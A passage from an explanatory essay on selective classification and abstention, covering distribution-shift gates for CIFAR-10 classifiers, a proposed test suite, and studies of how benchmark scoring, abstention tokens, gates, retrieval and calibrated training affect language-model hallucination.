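Here $f$ is the classifier's output, $p$ is the density of the training data and $q$ that of the new data. The gradient of $f$ points in the direction in which the output changes fastest, and $v$ describes the direction of the shift. Suppose the output is $x_1 - x_2$ and the training data follow a standard normal distribution. A shift of the mean by $(1,-1)$ gives $S_f = -2$, while a shift of the same size by $(1,1)$ gives zero, because it changes both coordinates equally and so leaves the output unchanged. In a similar experiment by Kozyra and Reinert, both prediction error and their measure depended strongly on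 the direction of the shift, while a score based on density hardly changed.

In practice the method needs a separate model to estimate the gradient of the training data's density. It may also miss unfamiliar inputs. If a house number lies deep inside the "truck" region, the probability of "truck" is close to 100% and hardly changes with the input. The gradient of $f$ is then almost zero, and so is the measure, although the answer is wrong.

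*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposes generalised selective classification, a criterion that covers both kinds of shift. The gate should accept an input if the classifier's answer is right and reject it otherwise. It should therefore reject every image of a house number, but only the blurred images of frogs that the classifier misclassifies.

This seems the best aim for a gate that decides which answers to give, and it makes results easy to combine. Suppose a system receives 10,000 CIFAR-10-C pictures at severity 5 and 10,000 house numbers, and performs as Jung and Lau's did. It accepts about 3,206 corrupted pictures and gets 3,002 right, and accepts 975 house numbers and gets none right. Gated accuracy is 3,002/4,181, or about 72%, even though the gate rejects 90% of the house numbers and the system is 93.6% accurate on the corrupted pictures it accepts.

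The shift can still matter to an operator under this criterion. A system can classify a blurred picture and also report that many recent pictures have been blurred. Detecting a change and deciding whether to answer are separate tasks, so a builder who needs both should use a separate score and threshold for each.

### A test suite

An evaluator should fix the classifier, score and threshold before running the following tests, and should also test the same classifier with the largest softmax probability as a baseline score. The tests are for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but each has an equivalent for other data.

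| Test | What to report | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | Coverage and gated accuracy, overall and by class | A gate that rejects too many familiar pictures or neglects some classes |
| SVHN | Rejection rate, with that of a crude smoothness score beside it | A gate that misses obvious novelty |
| CIFAR-100 without overlapping classes, and CIFAR-10 classes left out of training | Rejection rate for each unknown class | A gate that relies on image style, or misses classes close to known ones |
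| CIFAR-10-C at each severity | Gated accuracy, coverage and the share of rejected answers that were right | A gate that accepts many errors on damaged pictures, or rejects pictures merely for looking different |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with small patches of various colours | Rejection rate and accuracy for each colour | A gate that detects artefacts only in certain colours |
| If training used outliers, a different kind of outlier | Rejection rate, and accuracy on ordinary and corrupted pictures with and without exposure | Detection limited to the outliers used in training, or gained at the expense of accuracy |
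| A mixture in the proportions expected in use | Gated accuracy and coverage | Separate results that look good but combine badly |

The test with left-out classes requires training ten new classifiers, each on nine of the ten classes, with the tenth used as the unknown class. All the pictures come from the same source, so differences in style can't explain a good result. If the network is pretrained, the evaluator should also check whether the pretraining data contained the left-out classes. If attackers are a realistic concern, the test suite should include an attack on the whole system, with its rejection gate in place.

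If there is time for only two tests beyond SVHN, the best choices are unknown classes that resemble the known ones, and corrupted images. A stricter threshold rejects more images from unknown classes but also discards more correct answers on corrupted images, so a gate can't do well on both just by rejecting more.

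## Whether abstention reduces hallucination in language models

A language model can already output "I don't know", but whether it does so at the right times is an open question. To do so, it needs a signal that separates the questions it can answer from the ones it can't, and training that rewards acting on that signal. Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the rewards, but they first discuss where the errors come from.

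### Why rare facts produce errors

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to reproduce the statistics of a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof relates writing a valid statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. For the judging task, half of the statements come from the training distribution and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can act as a classifier here, by accepting a statement if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of errors in what the model writes then satisfies

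$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements that this classifier misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and under the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little total probability could lower its training loss by rescaling their probabilities.

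For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the classifier misjudges 10% of the statements and $\delta$ is 0.01, at least about 19% of the birthdays the model writes are wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that mentions it. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item is new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A model that imitates the text gives a date for these people as often as the text would, and nearly all of its guesses are wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that, in this case, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

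The exact bound also subtracts $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With a million examples this term is about 0.12, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to below 8%. With 100 million examples the guaranteed minimum is about 18%, so the simple version of the claim applies only to very large training sets.

Hallucination is still avoidable under this result. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, though it imitates ordinary text badly. The proof covers models that imitate the text well, so it explains why pretraining alone doesn't teach a model to abstain often enough.

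Language models also make errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the right answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which works through the letters one by one before answering, counts them reliably. For this kind of question, improving how the model finds the answer is more useful than having it abstain.

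### How scoring rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further and judge it on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

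They propose to penalise wrong answers instead. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-k$ and an abstention scores 0. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - k(1-p)$. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 0$ the model should always answer. With $k = 1$ it should answer above 50%, with $k = 3$ above 75%, and with $k = 9$ above 90%. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of $1/(1+k)$. An examiner who wants a threshold of $t$ should set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$. (The preprint pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives 67%.)

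Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in every question. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best for all examiners, because higher penalties favour models that abstain more often. They also want the rule added to the main benchmarks, since a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence beside the many that reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below follow from the others:

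| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Gated accuracy | 46% | 24% |
| Score per 100 questions with $k = 1$ | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks first with any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer. Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than GPT-5-thinking-mini, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. This suggests that GPT-5-thinking-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, although the models differ in more than their willingness to abstain. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains ($k = 1$), GPT-5-thinking-mini still guessed too much and would have scored higher by declining every question.

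Comparing one model with itself under different instructions is a cleaner test. The code for the 2026 *Nature* version of the paper, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, runs this test on four frontier models. It asks each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and varies only the instructions about abstaining. Developers can use the same design to measure how much instructions change a particular model's behaviour.

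Models from 2026 seem to differ widely in how often they guess. The blog Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. The hallucination rate is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. If so, GPT-5.5, which the blog lists as 57% accurate, was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined about 6%, which makes 0.65 errors per right answer. The blog instead divides 86% by 57% to get 1.51 confident errors per right answer, which can't be correct because the two percentages add up to more than 100% and so aren't shares of the same questions. The figures are second-hand and all three models already have successors, so they are only a rough indication.

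### What replaces the softmax score

Changing the incentives helps only if the model has some usable estimate of $p$. An image classifier can get one from its softmax output, which gives a probability for each of ten classes. A language model also uses a softmax, but over the next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities, and it depends on the wording as well as the meaning. If a model gives 30% each to "30 September", "September 30" and "the last day of September", the most likely string has only a 30% probability, though the model is 90% sure of the date.

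Free text has no fixed list of labels whose probabilities can be added up, and a biography with one false claim out of twenty isn't simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore use other signals of uncertainty.

Self-consistency is how often a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. A related score, semantic entropy, is the entropy of the sampled answers after they are grouped by meaning. A gate based on agreement would have rejected DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays. It would have been less useful when the model was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Ten trials gave only two different answers, both wrong, so at least half of the trials agreed on a wrong answer. Ensembles of image classifiers have the same weakness when their members share a mistake.

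Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer, such as "80%". It needs only one call to the model, but models that haven't been trained to report it tend to overstate their confidence.

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer will be right. It resembles the learned error scores for image classifiers, and needs access to the activations and a set of graded answers. The gate in *Unsure but Certain* was a hidden-state probe.

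### What counts as an unfamiliar question

Novelty is also harder to define for text. SVHN and CIFAR-10 come from different sources, so every SVHN image is clearly out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A question, however, can be unfamiliar in its wording, its subject or the fact it asks for.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The question may be rare in the training text, and some models get it wrong, but it has a correct answer, so it resembles a blurred photograph of a frog. A string of shuffled words has no correct answer and is closer to an SVHN image of a house number. A question about the birthday of an obscure person, as noted earlier, fits neither case.

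Abstaining may be easier for a model that has learned nothing about a subject. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in that language, while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence on each question. Rejecting house numbers is like declining every question in Māori. Most hallucinations that matter to users probably occur when a model has learned only part of a subject.

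### An added abstention token

In *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kanber (2025) treats language models as classifiers. He argues that they hallucinate mainly because they must choose from a fixed vocabulary with no way to abstain, and he adds a single ABSTAIN token to it. Language models can already abstain without this token, but it makes abstention easy to train and count.

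To teach a model when to use the token, Kanber corrupts some of the training inputs, for example by shuffling the words, and makes ABSTAIN the correct output for them. He first tested this on a tiny network that learned arbitrary pairs of tokens. Twenty pairs appeared 100 times in training, twenty appeared once, and twenty never appeared:

| Pairs | Plain network | With ABSTAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Seen 100 times | 100% right | 100% right |
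| Seen once | 100% right | 55% right, 45% abstained |
| Never seen | 95% confident and wrong | 100% abstained |

The fall from 95% to 0% is less impressive than it looks. The vocabulary had only 100 input tokens, and Kanber corrupted an input by adding a random offset to its token, which turned it into another token. If the offsets covered the whole vocabulary, the 400 or so corrupted examples averaged about four per token, and most of the "unseen" tokens would have appeared in training with ABSTAIN as the correct output. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject SVHN images after being trained on them.

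This would also explain the abstentions on pairs seen once, since each of those tokens had one example with its real answer and about four with ABSTAIN. Kanber calls these abstentions appropriate. But the plain network answered all twenty pairs correctly, so the added ABSTAIN token replaced nine correct answers with abstentions and prevented no errors in that group.

Kanber then trained a small language model, a distilled BERT, on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. When 10% of the training contexts were corrupted, the model abstained on 89% of nonsense questions, compared with none before. It also abstained on 3.2% of ordinary questions, and its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.0%.

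The token didn't reduce errors on ordinary questions. If accuracy is measured over all questions, the model was wrong on 41.9% before the change and 41.8% after. If it is measured only over answered questions, gated accuracy fell. The model had learned to recognise nonsense, which few users type, but was just as likely to answer a sensible question wrongly.

### An instruction and a gate together

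A builder who can't retrain a model can instruct it to abstain, or put a gate around it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested both. Her gate uses three signals between 0 and 1. $A$ is the agreement among three answers to the same question, $P$ is the overlap between answers to the question and to a paraphrase of it, and $C$ is the share of content words in the answer that also appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

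$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55.$$

She wrote 50 items, ten of each kind. The supplied text answered the question, lacked the answer, gave two contradictory answers, or discussed a related topic without answering it. In the last group, the question had no answer in the text and the prompt demanded a confident one. The table gives the share of all 50 items on which each OpenAI model answered wrongly or when it should have abstained:

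| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Gate only | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Instruction only | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The gate failed mostly on contradictory sources, where it let through 70% of the answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The models picked one source and kept repeating its answer. Hintsanen reports that these answers scored at least 0.67 for $A$, 0.46 for $P$ and 0.26 for $C$. Even at these minimums, $S$ is 0.54, just low enough to pass. All three signals measure whether an answer is stable and appears in the text, and an answer copied from one of two conflicting sources meets both conditions.

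Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both the instruction and the gate. Her results don't support this for the two newer models, which made no errors with the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate removed one of three errors. The test also favours caution. Abstaining was correct on 40 of the 50 items, so a system that always abstained would score 80% and never hallucinate. The gate alone scored 80%, 82% and 76% across the three models.

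The instruction made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o decline one of the ten answerable questions. That is 10%, but a single declined question is far too little data to estimate the rate.

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with no supporting text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 questions with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate. This is reasonable evidence that a gate can help when a model follows instructions poorly. But Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so a gate that blocked everything would also have scored perfectly. Without supporting text, $C$ is zero and the gate is much stricter. The test can't show how many questions the gate would block that the model could answer from memory.

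### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Many systems now retrieve documents and give them to the model with the question (retrieval-augmented generation). Retrieval supplies facts the model never learned, but the model still has to detect when the documents don't help. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested whether three small open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, could do this.

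He took 1,000 questions from two existing sets and paired each with different groups of five passages. In one condition the passages contained the answer, and in another they covered related topics but lacked it. For 532 questions he also made a misleading version by replacing the right answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same type. For example, he changed the singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer in a passage about a song. The other four passages didn't mention the right answer, so nothing in the text contradicted the false one.

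The questions stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the passages. When instructed to abstain if the text was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. They answered 41.6% on average when the evidence was misleading, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name.

Setiawan compared this instruction with four other policies. One gave no instruction about abstaining, and one asked the model to reason about the evidence first. The other two, the memory check and the contradiction check, also asked the model the question without any passages. The memory check abstained if the answer from memory was confident and differed from the answer based on the passages. The contradiction check used a second model and abstained if any passage contradicted the answer from memory.

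| Policy | Misleading evidence: answered | Good evidence: answered | Good evidence: known answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

A question counts as "known" if the model answered it correctly under the plain instruction, so that policy has no loss in the last column.

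The memory check avoided most misleading answers but also withheld half of the right ones. On the questions with a misleading version, the models got only 12% right from memory, so when memory and passage conflict, the memory is usually wrong. The check therefore abstains just when retrieval is most useful. The contradiction check failed when the planted passage gave the same wrong answer as the model's memory.

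It's debatable whether answering from a misleading passage is a hallucination. Setiawan told the models to use only the supplied text, and a model that repeated the planted name was following that instruction. Checking whether evidence is sufficient, as a model can be instructed to do, can't reveal that the evidence is false. To detect false evidence, a system needs another source to compare it with, such as a second, independent search.

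The study's calibration measures also need careful interpretation. Its AURC counts a justified abstention as correct, but the two checks set confidence to zero whenever they abstain, which puts good abstentions at the bottom of the ranking, as if they were likely mistakes. ECE is even more misleading if it also counts justified abstentions as correct. Setiawan uses ten bins and replaces each bin's average confidence with its midpoint. A system that correctly declined every unanswerable question with zero confidence would have an accuracy of 1 in a bin with a midpoint of 0.05, giving an ECE of 0.95. A very high ECE on unanswerable questions may therefore reflect correct abstention rather than overconfidence.

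### Training a model to state its confidence

The open rubric could also be used in training, by stating the penalty in the prompt and rewarding the model accordingly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. For each mathematics problem in the training set, they drew a threshold $t$ at random, stated it in the prompt, and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer.

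On competition problems, the trained model abstained about as often whatever threshold the prompt stated, so the training didn't work. The model declined too much even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at $t = 1$. These were preliminary experiments with one small model, so they don't refute the proposal of Kalai and colleagues, but they suggest that stating a penalty isn't enough, even when the rewards during training match it.

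Wu and colleagues then had the model write a confidence $p$ after each answer, and applied the threshold afterwards. They averaged the reward over all thresholds, after rescaling it to lie between −1 and 1. If $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is

$$R = 2pv - p^2 = v - (p - v)^2.$$

If the model states confidence $p$ and its answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. A model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30%, and −0.27 if it states 90%. The highest expected reward is $q^2$, so the model can also get more reward by being right more often. The threshold no longer needs to be in the prompt, and a user can change it without retraining the model.

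Wu and colleagues measured the result by dividing the number of right answers by the number of wrong ones, averaged over all thresholds, and comparing this ratio with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio rose by factors of about 2.2 and 1.2, respectively.

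Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a small model can know its limits better than a large one. But the measure compares each model only with itself. A model whose ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.1 gains more than one whose ratio rises from 2 to 2.5, although the second model gives fewer wrong answers per right answer both before and after. Small models also make more mistakes, so abstaining can help them more.

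Without any training on factual questions, the model had a calibration error on SimpleQA similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are far larger. The smaller model's confidence had apparently adjusted to a subject where its accuracy was low. Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill, separate from accuracy.

However, low calibration error doesn't prove that the model can tell which of its factual answers are right, since a model can be calibrated while stating the same confidence on every question. A model trained on mathematics could come close to this by learning to state low confidence when it hasn't derived its answer step by step. To abstain well on new questions, a model must also generally give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, which a risk-coverage curve on SimpleQA would measure. The transfer is encouraging for calibration, but it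 is weaker evidence that the model can select which answers to give on new subjects.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A model can always hallucinate less by answering fewer questions, so Wu and colleagues set a condition for abstentions as well as for answers. At a threshold of $t$, at least a share $t$ of the model's answers should be right. Among the questions it declines, the share it would have got right should be below $t$, because a higher share means it should have answered more of them.

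An evaluator can check the second condition by making the model answer every question it declined. Setiawan's data allow a similar comparison. When he added the instruction to abstain, 378 answers based on good evidence became abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers had been right. Abstaining on all 378 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 0.85 times as much harm as a right answer does good, since $0.458/0.542 \approx 0.85$. That could easily be true for a medical service, but it wouldn't be for a trivia game. In Kanber's toy experiment, the plain network had been right on all the declined pairs seen once, so those abstentions weren't justified at any threshold below 100%.

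A model doesn't always need to refuse the whole answer. If it doesn't know someone's exact birthday, it may still know that it falls in autumn, and it can ask which of two people with the same name the user means. For longer answers, Wu and colleagues also trained their model to give a confidence for each claim, so that an interface can highlight the doubtful ones. They keep the doubtful claims in the text because deleting one step can make the rest of a mathematical solution incoherent. The improvement on BeyondAIME was 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was smaller than the improvement from declining whole answers. Users still see the doubtful claims, so highlighting reduces harm only if they pay attention to it.
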